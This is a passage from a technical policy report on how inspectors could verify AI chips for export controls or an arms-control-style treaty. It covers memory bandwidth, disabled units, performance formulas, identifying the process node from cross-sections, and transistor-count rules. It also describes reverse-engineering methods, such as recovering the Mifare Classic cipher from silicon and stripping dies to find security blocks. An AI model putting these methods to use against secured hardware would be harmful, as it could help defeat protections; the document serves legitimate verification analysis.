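| HBM2E | 1,024 | 8 | 3.2 Gb/s | 410 GB/s |
| HBM3 | 1,024 | 16 | 6.4 Gb/s | 819 GB/s |
| HBM3E | 1,024 | 16 | 9.2 to 9.8 Gb/s | about 1,200 GB/s |
| HBM4 | 2,048 | 32 | 8 Gb/s | 2,048 GB/s |

The photograph of the Ascend 910 shows four interfaces of 1,024 bits, or 4,096 data wires. TechInsights gives the chip's memory bandwidth as 1,228 gigabytes per second, which is 2.4 gigabits per second on each wire, the HBM2 rate. NVIDIA lists twelve 512-bit memory controllers for the six memory stacks on the full GH100, which also gives 1,024 data wires per stack.

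An inspector can easily count the memory interfaces, and the number of channels helps narrow down the generation. The speed of the wires is less certain. Four generations of HBM share the same interface width, but their bandwidth per stack differs by a factor of four. The inspector can't always tell from the die which generation the chip uses. For example, NVIDIA designed the GH100 to work with either HBM2E or HBM3. The inspector can identify the memory from the markings on the memory dies, and can measure its speed on a working chip.

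Because of this uncertainty, inspectors may be unable to tell whether a chip is within a limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review of sales of certain AI chips to China if, among other conditions, the chip's total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. A die with six 1,024-bit interfaces would have about 4,900 gigabytes per second with HBM3 and more than 7,000 with HBM3E. It would reach the limit at about 8.5 gigabits per second per wire.

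The US definition also includes memory outside the package, so an inspector applying it would have to look for interfaces to ordinary memory too. The Ascend 910, for example, has two channels for DDR4, the standard server memory of the time. These are much slower than its HBM interfaces, but some other chips get all their bandwidth from ordinary graphics memory.

The memory stacks in the package determine how much memory the chip has now, while the memory interfaces on the die limit how much a manufacturer could attach by packaging the same die differently. CSET found that most models of the 910B use four stacks and one uses two. If these models share a die, an image of it would show the same interfaces for all of them.

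### Built units and enabled units

Most large AI chips contain units that never run. A speck of dust during manufacturing can ruin one compute unit and leave the rest of the die in good order, so the maker designs in spares, tests each die and switches off the faulty units. It may switch off working units as well, to sell a slower model or to meet an export limit. NVIDIA's figures for the H100 show the size of the gap:

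| | Full GH100 die | H100, SXM5 version | H100, PCIe version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming multiprocessors | 144 | 132 | 114 |
| Memory stacks | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| 512-bit memory controllers | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| Level-2 cache | 60 MB | 50 MB | 50 MB |

All three columns describe the same die design. An inspector who counted SMs on the die would overstate the SXM5 version by 9% and the PCIe version by 26%. Two chips with the same name can also have different units switched off, since NVIDIA specifies "7 or 8" active clusters for the PCIe version. One die is enough to establish how many units were built if the others are copies, but the number enabled can vary from chip to chip.

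A photograph of a die also may not reveal how fast the chip can exchange data with other chips. In 2022 NVIDIA introduced the A800, a version of its A100 for the Chinese market, after US rules restricted chips that combined high performance with fast links. The A100 exchanges data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second and the A800 at 400, although both use the same die. A photograph shows all the link circuits on either chip, so inspectors can't use it to tell the two apart.

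An image therefore gives an upper limit on the number of units the chip can use. To find out how many it does use, an inspector can read its fuses, which are tiny one-time switches that the factory sets after testing. The chip reads them at start-up to determine which units to leave off. The inspector can read the values electrically through a test port, if the operator explains which fuse controls which unit. Some fuses are thin metal strips that break when set, and an electron microscope may show the break. Others are set by punching a hole a few nanometres wide through an insulator, which is much harder to see. The inspector must also check whether anything can override the fuses, because if software has final control over which units are on, an update could switch the disabled ones back on.

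Electrical tests give a minimum for the number of working cores. Suppose an inspector runs matrix calculations on an Ascend 910B at 1.65 GHz. CSET estimates that a core performs at most 8,704 operations per cycle, or 14.4 trillion per second at that clock speed. If the chip sustains 260 trillion operations per second, at least 19 cores must be working. The true number could be higher, because real programs never reach the theoretical maximum. Failure-analysis laboratories can also observe a running die with a sensitive infrared camera, since active transistors emit faint light. On an H100, such a camera might show 132 active SMs and 12 dark ones.

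A test can't prove that the units that don't respond are permanently disabled, because the operator could be withholding a command that turns them on. A test and an image together put the number of usable units on this H100 between 132 and 144. Whether the remaining 12 matter depends on how permanently the maker disabled them. The laboratory should test and image the same chip, and it has to run the tests before it takes the chip apart.

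US export control already includes a check similar to the electrical half of this procedure. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires exporters who use the 2026 policy to have an independent American laboratory check every shipment. The laboratory picks a representative sample itself and confirms the declared processing performance, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and link speed. It must have no financial stake in the sale beyond its fee. A treaty inspectorate could borrow this arrangement. However, it would face an operator with more reason to cheat and more control over the chip's design, whereas an exporter's laboratory can usually rely on the maker's documentation and software.

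Negotiators could avoid much of the difficulty by limiting the number of units built on a chip, whether or not they work. Inspectors could then check compliance with one photograph. The 1991 START treaty took a similar approach to nuclear weapons when it attributed a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, whatever a particular missile carried. But chip makers' spare units would count against the limit. If a treaty allowed 132 built SMs, NVIDIA could not sell a GH100 with 132 working ones, because that die has 144. A higher limit would solve this, but it would let a maker with few defects enable almost every unit. The GH100's 12 spares equal 9% of the H100's 132 SMs.

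### From a count to a performance figure

US export rules measure arithmetic speed as total processing performance (TPP). The measure multiplies the number of operations per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers involved. Each multiply-add counts as two operations:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-adds per second × bit length

For most AI chips, total processing performance (TPP) is the data sheet's 16-bit speed in TFLOPS multiplied by 16, provided that speed excludes gains from skipping zeros. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* applies this to NVIDIA's H200, which runs at 989.5 TFLOPS and so has a TPP of 15,832. If a chip runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, as the Ascend 910 does, multiplying its 8-bit speed by 8 gives the same TPP.

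The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced an earlier four-part test for AI chips with simpler categories. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, a chip falls into the stricter category if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density (TPP divided by die area in square millimetres) is at least 5.92. Later rules still use TPP, and a rule of November 2026 applies it to whole data centres. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China and certain other countries. That is equivalent to about 760 H200s.

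The Ascend 910 shows how far an image gets an inspector towards this number. The rules govern exports under US jurisdiction and not Huawei's sales within China, so the chip serves here only as an example. The photograph gives 32 cores. According to TechInsights, each core does 4,096 16-bit multiply-adds per cycle, and a close image of one core could confirm the size of the multiplier array. At a clock speed of 1 GHz, or a billion cycles per second, this gives

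2 × 32 × 4,096 × 16 × 10⁹ ÷ 10¹² = 4,194

The chip reaches the TPP threshold of 4,800 at 1.14 GHz. TechInsights lists it at 1.0 GHz, which puts it below the threshold. CSET found a model rated at 320 TFLOPS, which puts it above the threshold with a TPP of 5,120. If all 32 cores were active in that model, it ran at about 1.22 GHz. Nobody could have distinguished the two versions from a photograph.

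CSET's figures imply that two models of the 910B, the 910B3 and 910B4, both have 20 active cores. The 910B3 is rated at 313 TFLOPS, or a TPP of 5,008, and the 910B4 at 280 TFLOPS, or 4,480. CSET concluded that their clock speeds were probably 1.8 and 1.65 GHz, respectively. Even a correct count of the enabled cores would therefore not show whether one of these chips is above or below the TPP threshold.

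| Chip | Active cores | Clock speed | TPP | Compared with 4,800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910, as listed by TechInsights | 32 | 1.0 GHz | 4,194 | Below |
| Ascend 910, fastest model | 32 (assumed) | about 1.22 GHz | 5,120 | Above |
| Ascend 910B3 | 20 | 1.8 GHz | 5,008 | Above |
| Ascend 910B4 | 20 | 1.65 GHz | 4,480 | Below |

The density test changes the outcome for the Ascend 910. If only the 456-square-millimetre compute die counts, the chip reaches the density limit of 5.92 at 0.64 GHz. The US definition includes every logic die with non-planar transistors, such as FinFETs, and the 910's separate input-output die probably has them. TechInsights gives that die's area as 168 square millimetres. With both dies, the chip reaches the limit at 0.88 GHz. Either way, it falls into the stricter category at its normal clock speed and would stay there if slowed to just under 1.14 GHz. An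 inspector can measure the areas very accurately but needs a cross-section to see which type of transistor the input-output die has.

The treaty also has to say which circuits count. Huawei left the vector units out of the 910's rating. CSET calculated that including them would raise the fastest model's rating from 320 to 340 TFLOPS. The chip would then reach a TPP of 4,800 at about 1.08 GHz instead of 1.14 GHz.

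The count of built units in the formula should be exact, and the number of multiply-adds per unit should be nearly exact if the analyst has identified the multipliers correctly. Clock speed is less certain because it depends on voltage, cooling and the quality of the individual chip as well as the circuit. An inspector can measure it during normal operation, then raise it until the chip makes errors or overheats. The highest stable speed is more useful than the declared one if the operator could change the setting later.

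Even the complete design may not be enough to determine a chip's performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in 2025 that performance can be hard to assess from a design file, and that customers may misstate it to the factories that make their chips. The agency therefore gave more weight to the number of transistors and the process node, which are easier to verify.

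## Identifying the process node and the factory from a few cross-sections

A chip's process node is easier to verify than its performance because nobody can change it after manufacture. An operator can lower the clock speed or switch off compute units, but the spacing between transistors stays the same. An inspector can measure that spacing on a few thin slices of the die, without running the chip or seeing the operator's drawings. The evidence for this comes from commercial teardowns and from a US export-control rule that relies on the same kind of measurement.

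### Why a few micrometres are enough

Standard cells sit side by side in long rows. To fit together, the cells in a row need the same height and gate spacing, and the lowest wires have to follow a fixed grid. The factory also prints the fins, the thin ridges of silicon that form modern transistors, in one series of steps for the entire die. STEEL Team and colleagues concluded that the processor cores and the memory they examined in Huawei's Kirin 9030 share a single grid of fins about 32 nanometres apart.

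A laboratory usually cuts its slices with a focused ion beam, which digs a trench on each side of a chosen spot and leaves a thin wall between them. The analyst lifts out the wall and puts it in a transmission electron microscope. Many of the published images of the Kirin 9030 are only 321 or 562 nanometres wide. The narrower width still spans a whole row of standard cells, which in this chip contains four fins. A picture of the whole stack of wiring is 4.59 micrometres wide, and its slice covers about three billionths of the die's area.

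Analysts prefer to measure pitch, the distance from one feature to the same point on the next. The measured width of a single wire depends on where the analyst places its blurred edges, but a consistent error in placing edges cancels out of the pitch. Measuring across many repeats reduces the error further. If the analyst can place each end of the measurement to within 1 nanometre, the distance across ten gates gives the average pitch to within 0.2 nanometres.

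Five dimensions do most of the work:

| Dimension | What it measures | Cut that shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Fin pitch | Spacing of neighbouring fins in one transistor | Fin-cut |
| Contacted gate pitch | Spacing of neighbouring gates, with room for an electrical contact between them | Gate-cut |
| Cell height | Height of one row of standard cells, between the power wires at its edges | Fin-cut |
| Metal pitch | Spacing of parallel wires on one layer | Fin-cut for even-numbered layers, gate-cut for odd-numbered layers |
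| SRAM cell area | Area that stores one bit in a cache | Height from the fin-cut, width from the gate-cut |

A fin-cut slices across the fins, so each fin appears end-on as a narrow post. A gate-cut runs at right angles to the fin-cut and shows the gates end-on. Analysts number the wiring layers upwards from M0, the lowest. Wires on successive layers also run at right angles to each other, so each cut shows only every second layer end-on. An inspector therefore needs at least two slices from each kind of circuit.

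The upper wires are a poor guide to the process because their pitch and number depend heavily on the design. Two phone chips from the same process can have very different upper layers.

### The Kirin 9030

Huawei's Kirin 9030 is a phone processor, not an AI chip, but studying it shows what a laboratory can learn about a manufacturing process when the manufacturer publishes little about it. SMIC makes the chip on N+3, the third generation of its 7-nanometre technology. In June 2026 STEEL Team and colleagues compared it with the Helio G99, a budget phone chip that the Taiwanese company MediaTek designed and TSMC makes on its N6 process. They also gave percentage changes from N+2, SMIC's previous generation, and most of the N+2 figures below are calculated from these.

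| Dimension | SMIC N+3 | SMIC N+2 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fin pitch | 30 to 32 nm | – | 34 nm |
| Contacted gate pitch | 57 nm | 63 nm | 57 nm |
| Cell height | 228 nm | 252 nm | 240 nm |
| M0 pitch | 32.5 nm | 40 nm | about 40 nm |
| M1 pitch | 38 nm | 42 nm | 57 nm |
| M2 pitch | 40 nm | 42 nm | 40 nm |
| M3 pitch | 44 nm | 44 nm | 40 nm |
| Logic density, in millions of transistors per mm² | 113.4 | – | 107.7 |

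The laboratory cut through all three types of general-purpose core on the Kirin and found a cell height of 228 nanometres in each. Sampling several cores matters because a process can offer more than one set of standard cells. TSMC's N6 has a compact set with two fins per transistor and a taller, faster set with three. An inspector who cut only into the faster cells would underestimate how densely the process can pack transistors. The laboratory found only the two-fin type in the Kirin.

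The laboratory measured only one type of memory cell, which uses eight transistors and has an area of 0.0463 square micrometres. That area fits the measured height of 406 nanometres and a width of two gate pitches. Most large caches use a smaller six-transistor cell, whose area the laboratory estimated at 0.0260 square micrometres but did not measure. An inspector who wanted to compare the process with others by its memory would also need to cut through one of the large caches.

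STEEL Team and colleagues warn that their smallest measurements come from a handful of cuts and are approximate. Their data give some idea of the error. The laboratory measured N6's fin pitch as 34 nanometres. Published figures generally put it at 33 for TSMC's N7, from which N6 derives, and N6 did not directly shrink the pitches. The laboratory also measured N6's M2 pitch as 43 nanometres instead of 40, probably because the designers had left some of the available wire positions empty.

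### From dimensions to density

To compare processes by a single number, analysts often use a weighted average of two common cells. A NAND gate with two inputs gets a weight of 60%, and a scan flip-flop, which has an extra input for testing, gets 40%:

density = 0.6 × (transistors in the NAND gate ÷ its area) + 0.4 × (transistors in the flip-flop ÷ its area)

Each cell's area is its height times its width, and the width is a whole number of gate pitches. The widths used here are a reconstruction: a NAND gate with 4 transistors across 3 gate pitches, and a flip-flop with 32 transistors across 19. For N+3, the NAND gate then covers 3 × 57 × 228 = 38,988 square nanometres, which is equivalent to 102.6 million transistors per square millimetre. The flip-flop covers 19 × 57 × 228 = 246,924 square nanometres, or 129.6 million per square millimetre. The weighted average is

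0.6 × 102.6 + 0.4 × 129.6 = 113.4

With these widths, the formula reduces to

density = 1.474 ÷ (gate pitch × cell height)

For N6, 57 and 240 nanometres give 107.7 million, which also matches the published figure. The same widths reproduce the densities of 137.8 and 163.6 million that STEEL Team and colleagues projected for two possible successors to N+3, so the reconstruction is probably right.

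An error of 1 nanometre in the gate pitch changes the calculated density by 1.8%, while the same error in the cell height changes it by only 0.4%. A magnification error affects both measurements, so if the microscope's scale is off by 1%, the density is off by 2%. N+3 and N6 differ in density by only 5%, so a scale error of 2.6% in one of the two images could make them look equally dense. The analyst can check the scale against the silicon crystal, whose atomic planes are 0.314 nanometres apart.

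The number of gate pitches in each cell is a larger source of error. A gap called a diffusion break electrically isolates neighbouring cells. Older processes used a double break, which takes up one more gate pitch than a single break. N+3 and N6 both use a single break. An analyst who wrongly assumed a double break would take the cells to be 4 and 20 gate pitches wide instead of 3 and 19, and would calculate the density of N+3 as 95.4 million, which is 16% too low.

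TSMC's processes show the same effect. The company advertised N6 as 18% denser than N7, although the pitches hardly changed. An extra gate pitch in the width of each N7 cell would account for almost exactly that difference. An inspector who measured only the pitches could not tell N7 from N6.

TechInsights had reached a similar conclusion about the Kirin six months earlier. Before its teardown, observers disagreed about whether the chip used a 5-nanometre process, a 6-nanometre process or an improved N+2. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) reported that the process was N+3, a scaled-down development of SMIC's 7-nanometre class, and that it remained well behind the 5-nanometre processes of TSMC and Samsung. The later figures, from a competing laboratory, support this. STEEL Team and colleagues treat 137.8 million transistors per square millimetre as comparable to TSMC's 5-nanometre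 process, and N+3 falls 18% short of that.

### One dimension can mislead

Intel's 18A is a much newer and denser process than SMIC's N+3, but an inspector who measured only the M0 pitch would conclude that SMIC had overtaken Intel, because the pitch is 32.5 nanometres in the Kirin and 36 in Intel's Panther Lake processors. STEEL Team and colleagues put N+3 at 38% less dense than the most compact 18A cells. Panther Lake mostly uses Intel's faster, less compact cells, but even those are about 44% denser than N+3.

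M0 wires, the lowest layer, only connect transistors within a cell. Intel moved the power wires behind the transistors, which freed space at the front and let it leave the signal wires further apart. SMIC has to fit power and signal wires on the same side, so it placed the M0 wires closer together. A treaty that banned wires closer than 34 nanometres would therefore prohibit the SMIC-made Kirin and permit Intel's Panther Lake.

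SMIC's N+3 and TSMC's N6 show the same problem. N+3's M0 wires are 19% closer together than N6's and its M1 wires 33% closer, but its M3 wires are 10% further apart. The overall density differs by only 5%. Negotiators who want to limit the process node would do better to set the limit on density and to list the dimensions and the type of diffusion break that inspectors must record.

Dimensions also describe only the product the inspector cuts open. Intel's 18A allows an M0 pitch of 32 nanometres, although Panther Lake doesn't use it. A measured pitch therefore proves that the factory can print features that tight, but the factory may be able to print tighter ones. If the operator claims a chip's process is no more advanced than a certain node, the inspector should cut into the densest logic and memory, where a tighter pitch is most likely to appear.

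### A slice from the wrong place

While looking for other types of logic cell in the Kirin's graphics units, the laboratory missed the logic and cut through a block of SRAM next to it. The SRAM looked like an unusual set of logic cells, with three fins of one polarity and five of the other in each row, and alternate rows reversed. The analysts realised the mistake after using energy-dispersive X-ray spectroscopy, which identifies chemical elements by the X-rays they give off under an electron beam.

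The memory cell was 406 nanometres high. Anyone who mistakenly used that as the cell height in the density formula would get about 64 million transistors per square millimetre instead of 113 million, and would probably assign the chip to an older generation.

An experienced team of analysts made this error even though it had a labelled photograph of the whole die. Inspectors can guard against it by marking each cutting site on the floorplan, photographing the surface again just before cutting, and mapping the elements in every slice. They should also cut the same type of circuit in more than one place, because a single surprising result might only mean they cut in the wrong spot.

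The misplaced slice was useful because it showed the memory pattern. The fins in the processor cores could have come from either of two printing methods, one of them unusually complicated. The memory pattern made the laboratory more confident that SMIC had printed lines 128 nanometres apart and divided each interval into four. An inspector who wants to know how a factory made a chip should therefore plan to cut through both logic and memory.

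### Who made the Ascend 910B?

The photographs that appear to show 25 AI cores on the Ascend 910B's die could not establish who made it. A light microscope resolves details of about 200 nanometres, while the gates of a 7-nanometre chip are roughly 60 nanometres apart. The photographs circulated with the assumption that SMIC had made the die, because Huawei had lost access to TSMC in 2020 and SMIC was the obvious Chinese supplier.

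In October 2024 TechInsights took apart a Huawei 910B and found a die made by TSMC. TSMC informed the US Department of Commerce and said it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020. According to press reports, the die matched one TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and TSMC stopped shipments to Sophgo. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. In November the US government ordered TSMC to stop supplying Chinese customers with certain advanced chips used for AI. In January 2025 it put Sophgo on its trade blacklist and tightened the rules for all chip factories.

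According to the consultancy Timewell, the US Bureau of Industry and Security also warned in May 2025 guidance that using an Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D could violate US export rules.

Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that TechInsights had found TSMC dies in several samples of the Ascend 910C, along with memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. TSMC replied that the dies appeared to be the same as those TechInsights had analysed a year earlier, and that it had stopped making them.

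SMIC is also widely believed to have produced dies for the Ascend series, so these findings do not establish that TSMC made every 910B. The floorplans of the TSMC and SMIC versions could look nearly identical in a photograph, so an inspector who wants to know where a stock of chips came from has to cross-section several of them.

### Features that point to a factory

A few cross-sections should be enough to separate SMIC's N+2 from TSMC's 7-nanometre family, the two likeliest sources of a 910B die. The most useful difference is the ratio of M1 wires to gates, which is 3:2 in N+2 and 1:1 in TSMC's N6. This ratio does not depend on the microscope's scale, so even a badly calibrated instrument would show it. However, TSMC also used a 3:2 ratio in its N7+ process and its 5-nanometre family, so the inspector needs the gate pitch and the cell height as well.

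Shapes and materials provide further clues. STEEL Team and colleagues found that the fins in N+3 are about 9.5 times as tall as they are wide, compared with 7.8 times in N6, and have sharper tops. In N+3, the electrical contact sits directly over the active part of the gate, whereas in N6 it sits to the side. The trenches that hold the Kirin's M0 wires narrow more towards the bottom than the trenches in the layers above. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* adds the dimensions of the vias and a reconstruction of the full set of masks, the patterned plates through which a factory prints each layer. Another factory would struggle to imitate all of these features because they result from hundreds of manufacturing steps. A name or logo etched on the die is much weaker evidence because any factory can print one.

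To recognise a factory, an inspector needs reference measurements to compare the chip with. Laboratories such as TechInsights have collected such measurements over many years. A new process is not in any collection, so analysts have to reason from its resemblance to older processes and from what they know about the chip's supplier. A treaty could require each factory to provide a reference die from every process it runs, made while inspectors watched.

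Even a perfect match identifies only the process, not the factory. According to STEEL Team and colleagues, SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to another Chinese manufacturer, Hua Hong, at the government's direction. If Hua Hong copies the process closely, its dies may have the same pitches as SMIC's. Inspectors might still find small differences in layer thickness or chemistry, but they would need reference dies from both companies to know which differences distinguish their dies.

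Cross-sections also reveal less about a factory's equipment than a treaty might require. US allies don't sell China the machines for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which can print very fine patterns in a single exposure. Without them, a factory has to build up the finest patterns in several steps. Slight alternations in the width of the Kirin's M0 wires are consistent with quadruple patterning, which divides each printed interval into four. The laboratory could distinguish double from quadruple patterning in its cross-sections, but it couldn't determine the wavelength of the light, and it declined to say which layers of any chip had involved EUV.

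### Production date and quantity

Identifying the process from a cross-section gives only the earliest date the die could have been made, since nobody could have made it before the process existed. The cross-section can't narrow the date further, because a factory may run a process with the same pitches for ten years and a die in storage doesn't visibly age. A year printed on the die is usually the year of the design, not of manufacture.

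Packages often carry a date code. STEEL Team and colleagues found a memory package from the Chinese company CXMT with a code for week 45 of 2025. The code gives the package's assembly date, which may be long after the factory made the die, and an operator can print a false code to mislead inspectors. If TSMC's account is correct, Huawei was selling 910Cs in 2025 that contained dies from before the 2024 cut-off. Under a treaty that banned production after a certain date, no image would show whether such a chip was legal stock or a violation.

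Inspectors also can't tell from one die how many others exist. The best-known estimate for the TSMC dies comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington. It reported in March 2025 that, according to government officials, TSMC had made more than two million of them. To check a figure like that, inspectors would need the factory's records of wafers started, masks used and dies shipped. Microscopy could help them decide which factory's records to request.

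### The US transistor-count rule

A January 2025 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which addresses factories that make chips for other companies, uses node, area and density as legal criteria. The rule presumes that a logic die is a controlled AI chip for data centres if it is made at the 16/14-nanometre node or below, or has non-planar transistors such as FinFETs. A fin-cut shows immediately whether the transistors are non-planar.

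The original rule offered three ways to overcome the presumption. The chip's designer could be one the US government had approved or authorised. The factory could package the chip itself, outside China and other listed countries, and attest that its "aggregated approximated transistor count" was below 30 billion. Or an approved packaging company could give the same attestation. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion for exports in 2029 or later. An earlier warning threshold was 50 billion, but the agency found that chips with fewer transistors could also reach the controlled level of performance.

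Nobody has to count transistors to apply the rule. It defines the approximated count of a die as

approximated transistor count = transistor density of the process × area of the die

where the density is the number of transistors that the process can fit into a square millimetre. "Aggregated" means that the limit applies to the finished package. A customer can't get below it by dividing a large chip into two dies and joining them again. This also matters for stacked chips. Huawei plans to place layers of logic on top of each other and to quote density per unit of package area, which makes each die look denser than it is. An inspector has to measure every die separately and add the results.

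The Kirin 9030 can serve as an example, although the rule was written for factories under US jurisdiction. Its die has an area of about 140 square millimetres:

113.4 million × 140 = 15.9 billion

If the area is correct to within 2 square millimetres and the density to within 2%, the transistor count lies between 15.3 and 16.4 billion, far below the limit. An N+3 die would reach the 30 billion limit at 265 square millimetres. With the same 2% error in density, an inspector could not tell whether a die of about 259 to 270 square millimetres was over the limit. Large AI chips are well above this range. The Ascend 910B's compute die covers 666 square millimetres, so at the density of TSMC's N7, roughly 91 million transistors per square millimetre, it would count as having about 60 billion transistors.

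The estimated count can be much higher than the real one. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors on a die of about 800 square millimetres, which TSMC makes on a version of its 5-nanometre process. At 137.8 million transistors per square millimetre, the formula gives 110 billion, or 38% too many. It overcounts because the density figure is for tightly packed logic, while a die also contains connections to other chips, analogue circuits and empty space. If the formula overcounted other chips by the same ratio, a die with 22 billion real transistors would reach the limit.

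For a treaty, this bias may be acceptable because it applies to everyone and makes the count hard to dispute. The choice of density is more likely to cause arguments. Intel's compact 18A cells are about 12% denser than its faster ones, so a die could be above or below the limit depending on which density the parties use. They could avoid this by agreeing in advance on one density for each process. An inspector would then only have to identify the process from a few slices and measure the area of each die.

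The rule was still in force in early December 2026, but in a narrower form. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) gave designers until 31 December 2026 to apply for approval and left the transistor limits unchanged. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, reduced the ways to overcome the presumption for designers in certain countries. According to Morrison Foerster, the remaining ways depend on where a designer is located or where its ultimate parent is headquartered.

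According to a Korean trade-press report, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), an attestation of a low transistor count no longer suffices for designers based in or owned from China, Russia and other listed countries, as well as Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. These designers now need the government's approval or authorisation. The report says the change is meant to stop Chinese-funded front companies in South-East Asia from splitting designs into pieces below the transistor limit and ordering them from Korean or Taiwanese factories.

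Within a day, TSMC told staff to halt affected Chinese orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer had a US licence, according to The Business Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). These customers can generally still order 28- and 40-nanometre chips that don't use high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. Previously, TSMC could clear some Chinese designs by checking their computing power and other technical characteristics. For these customers, the US government now relies on the designer's identity, because a correct measurement of one package cannot show what someone will later build from several.

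## Finding a specific block and checking that it is the declared one

Counts and pitches describe a chip as a whole. A treaty may also require a specific block, such as a security module that can switch the chip off. The inspector then has to find that block and check up to four claims about it, each stronger than the last: that a block of the right kind is at the declared place, that it matches its declared layout, that it connects to the circuits it should control, and that nothing on the chip can bypass it.

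The table shows what the inspector must image for each claim. It assumes a block of 4 square millimetres, which is large for a security module, on an 800-square-millimetre die of the 5-nanometre generation. As before, ten layers need 5-nanometre pixels and a single beam records ten million pixels a second.

| Claim | What the inspector images | Beam time | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
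| Presence: the block is at the declared place | The lowest three layers of the block | 13 hours | It could be a decoy or an altered copy |
| Match: the block has its declared layout | Every layer of the block | 44 hours | Its outputs could lead nowhere |
| Connection: the block reaches what it should control | The block, and a strip along each wire that leaves it | 44 hours, plus about an hour per centimetre of wire | A second route could exist elsewhere |
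| No bypass: nothing can get around the block | Every layer of the whole die | About a year | Software or memory contents could change the behaviour |

Beam time is much higher in the last row because a bypass doesn't have to touch the block. If a test port on the far side of the die can also load instructions, it bypasses an off-switch beside the network port, but images of the off-switch would look the same with or without that test port.

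### The Mifare Classic cipher

The evidence that someone can recover one block of a chip and ignore the rest comes from security researchers who wanted to break a product. *Reverse-Engineering a Cryptographic RFID Tag* (Nohl, Evans and colleagues, 2008) gave the first detailed account of recovering a cipher from silicon alone. The cipher was used in the Mifare Classic, a contactless card for building access and public transport, including London's Oyster card. Its maker, NXP, had sold more than a billion of the cards and had kept the cipher secret for 14 years.

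The chip has an area of about one square millimetre. A quarter of it is memory, a quarter is radio circuits, and half is digital logic. The team dissolved the plastic cards in acetone and polished the chips with very fine sandpaper. Even a slight tilt exposed several layers at once, so they photographed several sets of samples and used panorama software to stitch the images into a full picture of each of the six layers. A light microscope at 500 times magnification was enough for the photographs.

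The logic contained several thousand gates but only about 70 types. Someone marked an example of each type, and software found all the other copies, including rotated and mirrored ones. It searched for the largest gates first because some contain the pattern of a smaller gate. Searching the whole chip took less than ten minutes. The researchers then labelled each type's function by hand.

They now had a map of the gates but not of the connections between them. They knew the cipher used a 48-bit key, so it had to include a register (a row of flip-flops) of at least 48 bits and a number of XOR gates, which output a 1 when their two inputs differ. They also looked for units near the edges with few connections to the rest of the chip, as Nohl, Starbug and Plötz (2007) explained in a talk the year before. They found the register and the XOR gates in one corner, along with a circuit that had an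 output but no input and appeared to generate random numbers. The cryptography took up about 400 gate equivalents (each the size of a two-input NAND gate), less than a tenth of the chip's gates.

The team traced the connections by hand, and only in the cipher and the random-number generator. They caught their mistakes through repeated checks and statistical tests. For example, parts of a sound cipher should output 0 and 1 equally often, and a wrongly traced wire tends to upset that balance. They later wrote scripts to find the wires automatically. The scripts got over 95% of the metal connections right when compared with the hand-traced version, a figure Nohl and colleagues called preliminary.

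That error rate is tolerable for 400 gates. If each gate drives one wire, about 20 wires would be wrong, and a person can find them. One of Petrie's off-switch blocks, with just under 40,000 transistors, is equivalent to about 10,000 NAND gates, so the same scripts would leave around 500 mistakes. But an inspector, unlike the Mifare team, can compare the software's output with a declared layout. Each mismatch marks a place to look again, and most will turn out to be imaging errors.

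The researchers left out the control logic, which decides what enters the cipher and when, so their netlist showed how the cipher scrambled its inputs but not what the inputs were. To identify the inputs, they used a reader that let them control the timing of its exchanges with a working card. They guessed that the secret key and the card's identity number entered the register one after the other. They then altered bits of both at once and noted which combinations the card still accepted. From the pattern, they worked out the order of the inputs and the structure of the register. The structure matched the one they had already worked out from the photographs.

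Any partial netlist has this kind of boundary, where wires leave the imaged region and the inspector doesn't know what they connect to. Tests on a working chip can settle some of these questions. They worked well on the Mifare card because its maker had no reason to make it behave differently for a researcher than for a ticket gate. A cheating operator could build a chip that passes every test and changes its behaviour on a secret command. Nohl and colleagues also reported no camouflage or tamper protection in the card's circuit, and an inspector can't assume the same of an AI chip.

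The card's random-number generator produced only 16-bit numbers and restarted from the same state whenever the card received power, so each number depended only on how long the card had been on. By controlling the timing, the researchers made it produce the same number every time. This flaw was in the design, so an inspector comparing the generator with its declared layout would have found a match. A treaty inspection therefore also needs someone to review the design itself.

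### Narrowing the search with standard cells

A circuit of 400 gate equivalents would be hard to find on a modern AI chip, because at the density of an H100 it would fill a square about 4 micrometres wide. Even if the operator has declared the block's position, an inspector may still want to know whether the chip has a second block of the same kind, or what an unlabelled area contains.

Courbon (2019), in *Practical Partial Hardware Reverse Engineering Analysis*, tried to find registers and accelerators by imaging a single layer. The aims were to attack secure chips with lasers and to detect tampered ones. The main sample was a commercial 45-nanometre processor measuring 9.3 by 10.4 mm, and Courbon also imaged older 65-nanometre versions. After prying the die off its package, Courbon put it in hydrofluoric acid for less than ten minutes. The acid stripped away all the wiring and left only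 the regions at either end of each transistor, called sources and drains. Preparation took less than 40 minutes and cost a few dollars per sample.

An ordinary SEM then recorded about 4,500 images overnight in 8.5 hours. The pixels were about 65 nanometres wide, so a row of standard cells was 29 pixels high. The microscope's own software left faults where images met that would have disrupted the pattern search, so Courbon realigned the images with a separate program.

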